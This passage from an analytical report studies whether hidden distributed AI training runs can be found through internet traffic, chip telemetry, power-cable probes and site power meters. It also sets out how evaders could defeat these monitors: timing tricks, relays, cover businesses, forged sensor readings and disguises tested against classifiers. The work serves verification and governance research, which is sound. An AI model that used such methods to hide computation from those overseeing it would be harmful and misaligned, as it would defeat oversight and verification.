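R = D / T

Lidin and colleagues publish all four values for Covenant-72B. An uncompressed update would be 291 gigabytes (72.7 billion parameters at 4 bytes each). The nodes divided their updates into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each, adding most of what they left out to their next update. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, which made each block 146 times smaller. D is therefore about 2 gigabytes. Each round lasted 21 minutes and 10 seconds, so the average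 upload rate was only about 13 megabits per second.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (P) | 10 billion | 72.7 billion |
| Bytes per parameter (b) | 4 | 4 |
| Compression (c) | 4 | 146 |
| Data sent per synchronisation (D) | 10 GB | 2 GB |
| Time between synchronisations (T) | 46 min | 21 min |
| Average upload rate (R) | 29 Mb/s | 13 Mb/s |

INTELLECT-1 was the smaller run by a factor of eight, yet by this formula each of its nodes sent data more than twice as fast. A monitor therefore can't infer the size of a run from the traffic at one node. The length of the run doesn't affect the rate, so training the same model on the same nodes with ten times as much text would only raise the total FLOP tenfold.

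Downloads were much larger than uploads. Each Covenant-72B node downloaded every other node's update, up to 38 gigabytes a round, or an average of 240 megabits per second. An American home connection averages 310 megabits per second for downloads and 57 for uploads, according to Rahman. The run lasted about 6,200 rounds, or three months, and a node that stayed for all of it would have downloaded roughly 200 terabytes. A coordinator that combined the updates first could send each node far less.

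Lidin and colleagues report an exchange time of 70 seconds, with uploads limited to 110 megabits per second and downloads to 500. These figures are inconsistent, because at those speeds sending 2 gigabytes would take nearly two and a half minutes and fetching 38 gigabytes about ten minutes. The connections may have been faster than the stated limits. The length and peak speed of the bursts are therefore uncertain, but the averages are unaffected because they depend only on the amount of data transferred and the length of a round.

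Covenant-72B left other traces because of choices that a secretive developer would not have to repeat. All its updates passed through the storage service of one company, Cloudflare, and its participants appeared on a public ledger. Its chips also stopped work at regular intervals, whereas Google's learners keep training while data moves in the background. The formula does not cover designs like Orion-100B, which splits one copy of the model among several nodes that have to pass intermediate results to one another throughout training.

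The formula doesn't set a minimum either, because a developer can always compress more or synchronise less often. But the copies then drift further apart, and the developer needs more computing to make up for it. In Rahman's simulation, which gives only rough figures, the hardware for a run worth 10^25 FLOP costs $31 million with 100 megabits per second at each node, about $119 million with 30, and $2.8 billion with 10. If he is right, a developer who cut each node's bandwidth from 100 to 10 megabits per second would have to spend about 90 times as much on hardware, and would also have to house and power it.

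## Can network traffic reveal a distributed run?

The nodes of a distributed run have to exchange data, and sending much less of it makes training far more expensive, so the companies that carry the data are an obvious place to look for hidden runs. Encryption stops them from reading what the nodes send. But an internet provider must know the destination address of each packet (a unit of data that rarely exceeds 1,500 bytes) to deliver it, and can also record the packet's size, direction and time. If a customer uses a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through its own servers, the provider sees the relay's address instead of the final destination, but it can still measure how much the customer sends and when.

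Providers usually store flow records instead of details of every packet. A flow record gives a connection's two addresses, its start and end times and the number of bytes sent. On busy networks, providers often estimate these records from a sample of packets. Sampling makes the timing less precise but hardly affects estimates of large volumes. A node like those that trained Covenant-72B uploads about 4 terabytes (TB) a month, or 4,000 gigabytes, which takes at least 2.7 billion packets. A sample of one packet in 1,000 would still contain 2.7 million of them.

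In these records, a detector would look for customers who repeat the same kind of exchange many times a day, upload much more than others, keep this up for months, and communicate with the same few partners at the same times as other customers do. Some of these signs are easier to hide than others.

The rhythm of the traffic is probably the easiest signal to hide. Kryś and colleagues point out that a developer could lengthen the gap between exchanges by several steps to obscure any pattern. Newer methods also spread each exchange over the training that follows, so there may be no bursts to detect. Volume is harder to hide, because a developer whose nodes send less data needs more chips.

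How visible the coordination is depends on the size and layout of the run. If all 34 nodes in Rahman's simulated run of 10^25 FLOP sent their updates to one coordinator at 40 megabits per second (Mb/s) each, it would receive about 1.4 gigabits per second. That would stand out in a suburb but not in a commercial data centre. The Covenant-72B nodes exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service, which has many unrelated customers, so a connection to Cloudflare is no reason for suspicion. A small run has hardly any pattern to find. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, the cheapest simulated run has only two nodes, so a monitor would have to notice a single pair exchanging updates.

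### Why Rahman is pessimistic

According to Rahman, a run of more than 10^25 FLOP needs less than 40 Mb/s at each node, which is below the speed of an average American home connection. A developer with spare capacity can choose when to send the data, giving the traffic "almost any irregular pattern" without leaving the chips idle. Relaying the data through other servers makes it harder to link one node to the rest. He therefore rates monitoring by internet providers "very low" in effectiveness against both private and state evaders, and no other countermeasure in his table rates that low against both. He also expects it to place a "medium" burden on everyone else, and he advises against it.

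These ratings are judgements, not experimental results. Rahman's simulator has no detector, and he reports no test of whether a node's traffic can be distinguished from ordinary traffic.

Kryś and colleagues are less categorical. They consider a developer who splits a run among several cloud companies to stay below a reporting limit. They write that a monitor might detect this from how much data a pool of chips exchanges and with which addresses. But they add that this would be hard unless the cloud companies shared information, and that developers could probably mask the patterns.

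The two assessments differ mainly in where the monitor starts. Kryś and colleagues consider a monitor that starts with a known pool of AI chips, while Rahman considers one that has to search the general public's connections. A measurement that is useless for searching the whole internet might still work for checking a few thousand known sites.

### A slow connection can carry a great deal

Rahman compares the rate that a node needs with the speed of a home connection. But speed is only the most that a connection can carry, and households rarely come near it. A node that sent 40 Mb/s without stopping would upload about 13 TB in 30 days:

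40 × 10^6 bits per second ÷ 8 × 86,400 seconds × 30 days ≈ 1.3 × 10^13 bytes

OpenVault, which measures traffic for broadband providers, reports in *Upstream Ascending* (2026) that the average American cable subscriber uploaded 58.2 gigabytes a month in the second quarter of 2026. Spread evenly over the month, that is 0.18 Mb/s. The average cable connection could upload at 47.3 Mb/s, so subscribers used about 0.4% of their upload capacity.

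| | Average upload rate | Upload in 30 days | Multiple of cable average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average US cable subscriber | 0.18 Mb/s | 58 GB | 1 |
| Average US fibre subscriber | 0.29 Mb/s | 94 GB | 1.6 |
| Covenant-72B node | 13 Mb/s | 4 TB | 70 |
| INTELLECT-1 node | 29 Mb/s | 9.4 TB | 160 |
| Rahman's 40 Mb/s, if sustained | 40 Mb/s | 13 TB | 220 |

A node could thus stay within the speed that a household pays for and still upload 220 times as much as the household does. Counting downloads as well narrows the gap to a factor of 18, because cable subscribers averaged 711 gigabytes in both directions together, compared with 13 TB for the node. The American total does not seem unusual, since *Chorus data use climbs. Spark takes 5G lead in latest report* (Bennett, 2026) gives an average of 741 gigabytes for fibre connections in New Zealand in September 2026.

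Rahman writes of "less than 40 Mbps of traffic" without specifying whether this is an average or a peak, or whether it covers both directions. If it is an average upload rate, a node on the connection he uses for comparison, which uploads at 57 Mb/s, would have to send at full speed at least 70% of the time, day and night. No ordinary household does that, and the node would have little opportunity to disguise its traffic. If 40 Mb/s is a peak, and the average is closer to Covenant-72B's 13 Mb/s, the node could finish its uploads in less than a quarter of the day and would have much more freedom to choose when to send them.

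Rahman's simulation also suggests that keeping a run's cost down would increase its network traffic. With 300 Mb/s connections, the nodes in his cheapest run of 10^25 FLOP exchange updates every seven steps. With 1 Gb/s connections, the same type of node training the same size of model does so every two steps. More frequent exchanges keep the copies of the model closer together and waste less computing, so a developer who wants to save money will use the extra bandwidth. Leaving it unused to avoid notice would mean buying more chips.

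Slowing a node's connection to 10 Mb/s, the slowest speed in Rahman's price list, would not make its traffic look like an average household's. A node that kept such a connection busy would still upload 3.2 TB a month, about 56 times the average for cable subscribers, and the hardware would cost about 90 times as much as at 100 Mb/s.

With better compression, a node might no longer upload enough data to stand out. Compression improved about 36-fold in the 15 months between the reports on INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. Another improvement of that size would reduce the monthly upload of a node like Covenant-72B's to about 110 gigabytes, twice the present cable average. Nobody has shown that this is possible without damaging the model.

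Ordinary uploads are also growing. Telecompaper's *Global Q3 uploads reach over 59.4 GB per subscriber* reports that average monthly uploads rose from 48 to 59.4 gigabytes in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If uploads kept growing at that rate, the average subscriber would take about 20 years to upload as much per month as a Covenant-72B node does now.

### The few customers who already use that much

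The heaviest internet users are harder for a monitor to distinguish from nodes than average customers are. OpenVault found that 0.23% of cable subscribers used more than 5 TB a month, counting both directions. If a monitor flagged every connection above 5 TB among 10 million, of which 100 belonged to nodes, it would flag the nodes and about 23,000 other customers, so only about one in 230 flagged connections would belong to a node.

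This is a useful first filter, considering that it uses only a single number that providers already collect. It removes more than 99.7% of the innocent connections and probably misses few nodes of the kinds in the table. But it would have to flag about 230 times fewer innocent connections for half the alarms to be real, and the group of connections above 5 TB grew by 34% in a year.

A limit on uploads alone should work better, because most people who use a lot of data are watching video, which they download. OpenVault's report does not give the share of subscribers who upload more than 4 TB a month. If that share were one in 100,000, half the alarms in this example would be real. Large providers could find the share from their existing records.

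A test based only on the ratio of downloads to uploads could mistake a training node for a household. Cable subscribers download 11.2 times as much as they upload, according to OpenVault. A typical Covenant-72B node downloaded about 16 times as much as it uploaded, because it fetched the updates of all the other nodes. Its traffic volume does distinguish it from a household, since it downloaded roughly 65 TB a month.

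### Business premises

All these comparisons are weaker if the node is in an office, a workshop or a small data centre, where a developer has good reason to put it. Rahman observes that each node holds hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a better internet connection adds almost nothing to the cost. A business connection with high upload speed would not attract attention by itself.

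Sending 13 TB a month would not be unusual for some businesses either. It is about 430 gigabytes a day, which a film studio might send to a remote backup every night. Ten security cameras that each transmit 4 Mb/s to a recording service produce 40 Mb/s around the clock, for years. Their traffic matches the node's in volume and persistence, and it goes to the same service every day.

Public figures do not show how many businesses upload 13 TB a month. POTs and PANs' *Broadband Usage 1Q 2026* (2026) describes OpenVault's averages as combining households and small businesses, so they do not measure either group separately. In May 2025 OpenVault reported that businesses' uploads and downloads on "peak days" had each more than doubled as workplaces reopened after the pandemic, so a baseline for businesses can shift quickly.

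Some innocent traffic may come to look more like training. OpenVault's *OVBI* attributes 25.5% of uploads at the level of 1 gigabit per second and above to AI cloud sync. Programs that continually copy a user's files to an AI service make frequent, automatic uploads to the same address, which are among the signs a detector would look for.

A monitor can still investigate the business behind the traffic. It can check whether the data goes to a known backup provider. A studio can also show the monitor its films, and a security company can show its cameras. These checks take time, and some need the business's cooperation, so they are more practical for hundreds of businesses than for tens of thousands.

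The monthly-volume test therefore only partly supports Rahman. He is right that a node can use an ordinary connection, but wrong to suggest that its traffic would then look normal for a household. His pessimism about detection is more plausible for business premises, but checking it would require a distribution of business traffic, which neither he nor OpenVault has published.

### What other traffic detectors have achieved

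Neither Rahman nor Kryś and colleagues cite an experiment that detected low-communication or federated training from traffic on the open internet, and there may be none. The closest evidence comes from detectors built for other kinds of encrypted traffic.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unauthorised AI programs on company computers, summarises several experiments with AI services. Chatbots often send their answers piece by piece, and the size of each encrypted packet reveals the length of the piece inside. Weiss and colleagues used these lengths alone to reconstruct 27% of a chatbot's responses and infer the topic of 53%. A method called Whisper Leak used the size and timing of packets to infer the topics of users' questions to 28 models.

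Other researchers identified the software behind the traffic, which is closer to a monitor's task. AgentPrint recognised which AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks) had produced a traffic recording, with an F1 score of 0.866. This score combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of cases found, and a perfect detector scores 1. In a larger comparison, a classifier identified the underlying model with 97.7% balanced accuracy, an average that weights rare and common categories equally.

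Encrypted traffic can evidently reveal a lot, but the chatbot results depend on a weakness that training does not share. To avoid making the user wait, a chatbot sends each piece of an answer as soon as it is ready, so the pattern of packets depends on the content. A training update is one large block of numbers, about the same size every time, and the developer can send it at any convenient speed.

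The scores would also be far too low for a search of the general public. Suppose a training detector correctly classified 97.7% of nodes and 97.7% of innocent connections. Among 10 million connections, it would find about 98 of the 100 nodes but also flag 230,000 innocent customers, ten times as many as the simple 5 TB limit would. *Detecting Shadow AI* lists other drawbacks. Someone has to record traffic at a suitable point on its route and train a separate classifier for each agent and provider, and the classifier's result is still only a probability.

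Classifiers can be less accurate on real traffic than in the laboratory. *Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) used genuine traffic from Tor, a network that relays users' connections to hide which websites they visit. Its classifier was more than 95% accurate at recognising five popular websites, but less than 80% accurate with 25. A monitor looking for hidden nodes would also lack confirmed examples to learn from.

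### Matching the two ends of a relay

Researchers have also used Tor to test flow correlation, which tries to match the traffic entering a relay with the traffic leaving it. A monitor could use the same method to link nodes that communicate through intermediaries, without reading the data they send. If one customer sends a distinctive series of bursts and the same series appears on another connection a moment later, the two connections are probably carrying the same traffic.

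In *DeepCorr* (2018), Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr trained a neural network to recognise such pairs despite Tor's delays. With about 900 packets from each connection, it reached 96% accuracy, compared with 4% for the best earlier system under the same conditions. Those 900 packets carry less than a megabyte. A single Covenant-72B update is about 2,000 times as large, so a monitor following a training run would have plenty of data.

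Training traffic is harder to match by timing than Tor traffic, because training can tolerate longer delays. Tor has to forward packets quickly because people are waiting for web pages, and this preserves much of the original timing. Rahman finds that ordinary network delays have no significant effect on the cost of a training run, and Google's learners keep working while updates are in transit. A coordinator also combines the updates it receives and sends out something new, so its outgoing data need not match any one incoming stream in size or timing.

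Flow correlation also requires the monitor to watch both ends. In a run spread over several countries, the nodes may have different internet providers, each of which sees only its own customers' traffic. Someone would have to collect the providers' records in one place, much as Kryś and colleagues want cloud companies to share theirs. And since innocent pairs of nodes vastly outnumber hidden ones, even 96% accuracy would be useful only after other evidence had narrowed the list of candidate pairs.

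### What hidden mining can teach

Cryptocurrency mining is a closer parallel in some ways. Miners run repetitive calculations on their chips for months, and some hide the work because they are using an employer's computers or machines they have broken into. Most miners belong to a pool, whose server hands out work and collects the results.

*Detecting Cryptocurrency Miners with NetFlow/IPFIX Network Measurements* (Muñoz, Suárez-Varela and Barlet-Ros, 2019) describes a classifier trained on flow records. It detected miners about as accurately as methods that inspect the contents of packets, while using fewer resources. Miners produce very little traffic, but they are recognisable because they hold long connections to a pool and exchange short messages in a regular pattern. A developer who reduced a training node's traffic to the level of a household might still be detected if the remaining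 traffic had an unusual pattern.

But mining software has to follow the pool's rules, so thousands of miners produce similar traffic, and a researcher can record more examples by running the same programs. A monitor could likewise run DiLoCo on its own machines and record the traffic. A detector trained on those recordings should recognise developers who run the published software unmodified, which may include many who are careless or have nothing to hide. However, a developer who controls every node can change the software on all of them at once, and the detector might then miss every node.

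### How much extra traffic can stay hidden?

The experiments leave open whether a patient monitor would eventually win. A result from the theory of covert communication gives a partial answer.

Suppose an office uploads an average of μ gigabytes a day, with random variation from day to day of typical size σ (the standard deviation). The monitor knows both numbers. A hidden node then adds δ gigabytes a day. After n days the extra traffic amounts to nδ. The random variation in the total has grown too, but only to σ√n, because high and low days partly cancel out. The ratio between them is

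z = nδ / (σ√n) = δ√n / σ

However small δ is, z keeps growing until the excess is too large to be chance. To keep z below a safe limit c, the evader must keep the total extra traffic over n days below cσ√n, so four times as many days allow only twice as much hidden data.

If an office uploads an average of 100 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and the safe limit is z = 2, a training node there could hide 2 × 20 × √100 = 400 gigabytes over 100 days, or 4 gigabytes a day. A Covenant-72B node would upload about 135 gigabytes a day, exceeding the first day's limit of 40 gigabytes.

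Boulat Bash, Dennis Goeckel and Don Towsley proved a version of this square-root law in 2013 for messages hidden in the random noise of a communication channel. In n uses of the channel, a sender can pass on only about √n bits. If the sender tries to send more, either the watcher almost certainly detects the message or the receiver cannot decode it reliably. Goeckel, Towsley, Ramin Soltani and Amir Houmansadr later extended the result to internet packets. If a watcher sees only the timing of packets, a sender can add only about √n packets to a random stream of n ordinary ones without being caught.

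Training needs to send a roughly constant amount of data every day, but under the law the amount that evaders can safely send per day shrinks towards zero. However, the law assumes that the watcher knows exactly what normal traffic looks like, and a monitor rarely does.

If the monitor knows only that similar offices normally upload between 50 and 250 gigabytes a day, it cannot tell an honest office that uploads 235 from one that uploads 100 and hides a node sending 135. Watching for longer measures the office's average more precisely but does not reveal what that average would be without a hidden node. This uncertainty does not shrink with √n, so the evader can hide the same amount every day for as long as it likes. Later work on covert communication confirms that when the watcher is unsure how much noise to expect, the amount a sender can hide may grow in proportion to n.

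The evader can also deny the monitor a baseline of normal traffic by opening a new office and starting training at once. The monitor then has to compare the office's traffic with that of similar businesses, and traffic varies much more between businesses than it does from day to day within one. A node is therefore easier to detect in an established office than in a new one, if someone kept records of the established office's earlier traffic.

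The law also doesn't cover substitution. It limits how much data a sender can add to someone else's traffic, but an evader might run a business whose declared activity involves large uploads and send training data instead.

A monitor could reduce its uncertainty by grouping businesses by trade and size, keeping several years of flow records, and measuring how much traffic varies within each group. The smaller the variation, the closer the monitor is to the conditions under which the square-root law protects it. It is already fairly close for households, where OpenVault measures millions of subscribers, but it may be far off for businesses.

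### Would weaker encryption help the monitor?

Rahman assumes that a monitor cannot read the data. A monitor that could read it would not need to guess from traffic volumes, because the content of an update would show that a model was being trained. Events at the end of 2026 raised the question of whether this assumption would continue to hold.

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies added that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption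 designed to withstand future quantum computers. The NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken the older methods it wanted removed.

The agencies gave few details. According to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the NSA did not specify which systems were affected. Two days before the warning, the AI company Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which some newer post-quantum systems rely on. Anthropic said the results had no practical effect on current security. A US official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery.

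None of this yet lets a monitor read a node's traffic. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. The US standards agency NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its own post-quantum standards, but urged organisations to adopt them faster, which an evader can also do. Rahman's premise therefore holds for now, although an intelligence service with an undisclosed method could be an exception.

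A later breakthrough might make old encrypted traffic readable. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes "Harvest Now Decrypt Later", in which intelligence services store encrypted data in the hope of reading it one day. A monitor could do the same with suspicious connections and perhaps prove a violation years later. But 10,000 connections carrying 13 TB a month each would fill 130,000 TB of storage every month, and the developer would have had the finished model for years by the time anyone could read the data.

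## Can measurements at a known site tell training from other work?

A monitor that cannot read a training run's network traffic can measure the chips instead, if it has access to the building that houses them. Chips draw current, give off heat and emit radio noise, and all three vary with the computation. Engineers call these signals side channels because a monitor can measure them without reading the computation.

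Five studies published between June and November 2026 tested what a monitor can learn from side channels and from the chips' own sensors. They suggest that a monitor can recognise training at a site it already knows and can equip with instruments, and that hiding training there usually uses up a lot of computing capacity. Nearly all the evidence comes from single machines or simulations.

### Why training has a beat

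In a conventional run, all the chips alternate together between computing and exchanging gradients. Computing takes more power, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with every step. In a 2025 model by Ko and Zhu, which draws on published measurements, each step lasts about a second, computing fills 55–80% of it, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. With thousands of chips, the swings are large enough to concern electricity grid operators.

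When a server runs a finished model for users, its power draw fluctuates a great deal but, unlike in training, usually has no steady rhythm. The server answers many users at once, and requests join and leave the batch at every step. Each request starts with a short burst of heavy work while the model processes the prompt, followed by lighter work as it generates the answer.

The steps also differ. Serving only runs text forward through the model. Training does this too, then works backwards to find the gradient, which takes twice as much computing as the forward run, and updates the parameters. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as serving for the same amount of text. Monitors can't use this ratio directly, because they don't know how much text a chip has processed. But the update causes a brief dip in power that doesn't occur in serving, and a fast enough instrument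 can record it.

### The chip's own sensors

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. (Rahman also wrote in May that the problem appears to favour evaders.) They sampled the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Of these, 867 were training, 352 serving, and the rest other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The readings contain nothing about the AI model or its data, so a company could share them without revealing its secrets.

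The classifier labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows but wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. At that rate, a chip doing only permitted work would set off about 88 false alarms a day, so a monitor would have to combine many windows before acting.

Rahman and Tajdari produced the collection's 421 disguised training runs over five rounds. In each round they invented new disguises, then retrained the classifier to catch them, ending with 20 families of disguise. A classifier trained only on undisguised work caught anywhere from none to all of the disguised runs, depending on the family. Once retrained on examples of a disguise, it caught every run that used it.

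A real evader would use a disguise that the monitor had not seen. To imitate this, the study left each family out of the classifier's training in turn, then tested the classifier on that family. Detection averaged 92% and fell below 90% for only five of the 20 families. In the final round, the evader knew how the classifier worked, and detection of the two resulting families was 43% and 87%. These figures assume that the monitor had since learned from similar attacks. Against the version the evader had studied, up to 94% of the attempts succeeded. A monitor would therefore need to keep its current classifier secret or replace it often.

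Rahman and Tajdari concluded that "Defenders are structurally favored" in this setting. Rahman's pessimism in May was about internet traffic, whereas here the monitor has a live feed from the chip doing the training.

The operator could forge the readings or replay old ones, because the feed passes through software the operator controls. The method relies on special hardware that would prevent this, but nobody has built it yet. For 49 of the workloads, a smart plug also measured the power of the whole computer. Several of the disguises more than doubled the power used by parts of the computer outside the graphics chip. The plug recorded this increase, which the chip's sensors missed completely.

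### A probe on the power cable

A monitor that brings its own instrument does not have to trust the operator's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 activities unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, serving and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

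They then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. They trained a classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time, and the other between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the dip left by each parameter update raised this to at least 98%. But they designed that rule after seeing where the classifier failed, so its success is little evidence of how well it would work against a new disguise.

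A classifier that works on one laboratory's recordings may not work on another's. Gargiulo and Kulp published two versions of their classifier, and Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested both on new recordings from an H200. The two versions gave different results, and a monitor could not have known in advance which to expect. One caught all three runs that used a particular disguise, but it also flagged every window in which the chip was processing prompts. The other flagged only 2.4% of those windows but missed one of the three disguised runs entirely.

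Kimpson therefore tested the remedy that Scher and Thiergart had proposed. Inspectors first record the current while the chip does the work its operator has declared. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current stops resembling the recordings. The method needs no examples of training, disguised or not.

The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip running a small language model. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous use, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

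That last figure is limited evidence, because the chip was serving for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours and idle for the rest. The detector raised no false alarms during that half-hour, but a test that short cannot rule out a true rate of six an hour, or about 150 a day for each chip. None of the five disguises was tailored to the detector, and they did not include the type that had most often defeated the earlier classifiers.

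The method also depends on trustworthy recordings. If an operator manages to train while the inspectors are recording, the monitor may learn to accept training and fail to flag it later. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and later run some training themselves to check that it triggers the alarm. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, and undeclared scientific computing triggers it as readily as training does.

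### One meter for a whole data centre

Fitting a probe to every chip would be burdensome at a large site. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied what a monitor could learn from a single meter on the site's power supply. They looked for the regular pattern that the exchanges produce in the site's power use.

The beat is not perfectly regular. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheating part or a congested cable can change the pace for seconds or hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses a drifting beat. The authors borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, which follows the beat as it moves:

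1. Cut a five-minute power record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power oscillates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the frame's median.
3. Choose one frequency in each frame so that together they form the strongest continuous path. Large jumps between neighbouring frames count against a path.
4. Raise an alarm if the path's average score exceeds a threshold.

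If L(k, j) is the logarithm of the relative strength of frequency number k in frame j, the score is

V = (1/N) max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

where N is the number of frames, k_j is the frequency chosen in frame j, and λ sets the penalty for jumps. Serving may produce strong oscillations, but they appear at different frequencies from one frame to the next, so no smooth path collects a high score.

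The threshold was set so that 1% of windows would exceed it at a site that was only serving a model, apart from some small training jobs in the background. The training sites ran small background jobs too. When training was not disguised, the method detected at least 96% of training windows, however much the beat drifted. That is within four percentage points of the estimated rate for the best possible test, the Neyman-Pearson likelihood ratio test. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% without drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The meter can be quite simple, but it must take at least two readings a second. With one reading a second, detection dropped to 33%.

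All of these power records are simulated. The training part of the simulation follows Ko and Zhu, who could not check their model against a real data centre because operators keep their power measurements secret. The authors devised the serving part themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. So the 96% is a prediction about real measurements, and it depends heavily on whether real serving is as irregular as they assume.

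Other machinery can also draw power in a regular rhythm. Simulations covered five kinds of work that resemble training in rhythm but produce no model, including a regular stream of user requests and a power controller that switches on and off. Three classifiers, each using more information than the path score alone, flagged all five as training in at least 97% of cases. A better classifier would not solve this problem, because if two activities produce the same power record, no analysis of that record can separate them. The false-alarm rate at a real site would depend on how common such machinery is, which nobody has measured.

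### From five minutes to a whole day

The authors then tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in all. Detection stayed at 95% or more in 43 of them. The most successful disguise hid 55% of the five-minute windows, and a variant of it hid 73%.

The 73% chance that a single window escapes is not enough to work out how long a run could stay hidden, because a run's windows are not independent. If they were, a run would have only a 2% chance of getting through an hour, which contains 12 windows. In the simulation, 56% of the runs got through the first hour.

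The calculation fails because the windows of one run resemble each other. A run keeps roughly the same pace and background activity all day, and these largely determine how visible it is, so a run that is hard to detect in the morning is still hard to detect in the evening. Some runs stood out in almost every window, while others triggered hardly more alarms than a site that wasn't training would, and the average of 73% describes neither group.

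A day has 288 windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window would produce about three alarms a day at an innocent site. A monitor therefore cannot treat a single alarm as proof.

Kimpson and colleagues dealt with both problems by simulating 200 disguised runs for a full day each and adding up the evidence as the day went on. For each window they calculated p, the share of 5,000 innocent windows that scored at least as high, and converted it into

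e = 1 / (2√p)

They multiplied these values together and raised an alarm once the product passed 1,000. A score that only 1% of innocent windows reach multiplies the product by 5, while a typical innocent score multiplies it by about 0.7. For an innocent site e averages 1, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below one in 1,000, however long the monitor watches. This guarantee requires innocent windows to be independent. They nearly were in the simulation, where 2,000 innocent days produced three false alarms, but they may not be at a real site.

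With the disguise that hid 73% of windows, the test caught 44% of the runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. With the disguise that hid 55%, it caught every run within six hours.

Watching for longer would not help much with the remaining 13%. In 25 of the 200 runs the evidence did not grow on average, so this test would never have caught them. These runs are an example of the problem with correlated evidence described earlier.

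In the earlier example, 10,000 sites are known to hold AI chips, and 100 of them are nodes in a hidden run. If every node used the better disguise and the simulated rates held, a monitor using this detector would get about 87 real alarms and about ten false ones after a day. Few internet-traffic tests could come close to that. But the estimate leaves out innocent machinery that also runs in a regular rhythm, which could easily add hundreds of false alarms.

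### What it costs to hide

The case for the evader included no measurements to support the claim that disguise adds little overhead. These studies provide the first such measurements for disguising what chips do, rather than what they send over the network.

Gargiulo and Kulp found that their four disguises reduced the speed of training by 28% to 69%, depending on the disguise and the model. The same training would therefore take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

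The two disguises that worked best against the site meter did not slow the chips, but they made the model learn less from each piece of text. Kimpson and colleagues measured this by training a small model of 30 million parameters with and without them. Training with the disguise that hid 73% of windows took 93% more computing to reach the same quality, or 81% more after they tuned the training settings for both the disguised and undisguised runs. The other disguise hid only 55% of windows but required 267% more computing.

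The more effective disguise also added less overhead. Monitors should therefore be cautious, since better concealment does not always require more overhead, and a wider search might find a disguise that requires even less. The authors say they tried only a limited range and did not test whether the overhead is the same for large models. They also mention other ways to conceal training that they did not simulate.

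A 93% penalty, if it applied to a large run, would nearly double the hardware or the time required. Rahman priced the hardware for a distributed run of 10^25 FLOP at $31 million, so the disguised version would need about $60 million of hardware.

### How much computing can a power meter miss?

Recognising training does not show how large a run is, and the legal thresholds are all based on size. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked whether a monitor could use a chip's energy consumption to calculate how many operations it performed.

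The obstacle is that operations do not all cost the same. A chip's power draw is

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the overhead, such as cooling and idle circuits. The meter gives only P. Many cheap operations can use exactly as much energy as a few expensive ones, and r depends on the type of arithmetic, the numbers involved and the chip's voltage.

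The authors assume that the operator really performs the work it has declared, and ask how much undeclared work could run beside it without pushing the energy bill above what the declared work could plausibly explain. They call the answer β and express it as a fraction of the machine's full capacity for the declared type of work:

β = min [ h(r_high − r_low)/r_hidden + ΔE₀/(r_hidden × C), (1 − h)γ ]

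The first expression in the brackets is the limit set by energy. It contains three things that the monitor does not know:

- **The cost of declared work.** Each declared operation might use as little as r_low or as much as r_high. If the monitor has to allow for the higher figure and the true one is lower, the difference is available for hidden work. It grows with h, the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work occupies.
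- **The overhead.** ΔE₀ is the gap between the highest and lowest plausible overhead energy during the period, and C is the number of declared-type operations that the machine could perform in that time.
- **The cost of hidden work.** r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. The lower it is, the more hidden operations fit into the same amount of unexplained energy.

The second expression is the limit set by time. Hidden work can use only the free fraction of the machine, 1 − h, though it may run faster than the declared work by a factor γ. The true limit is the smaller of the two expressions.

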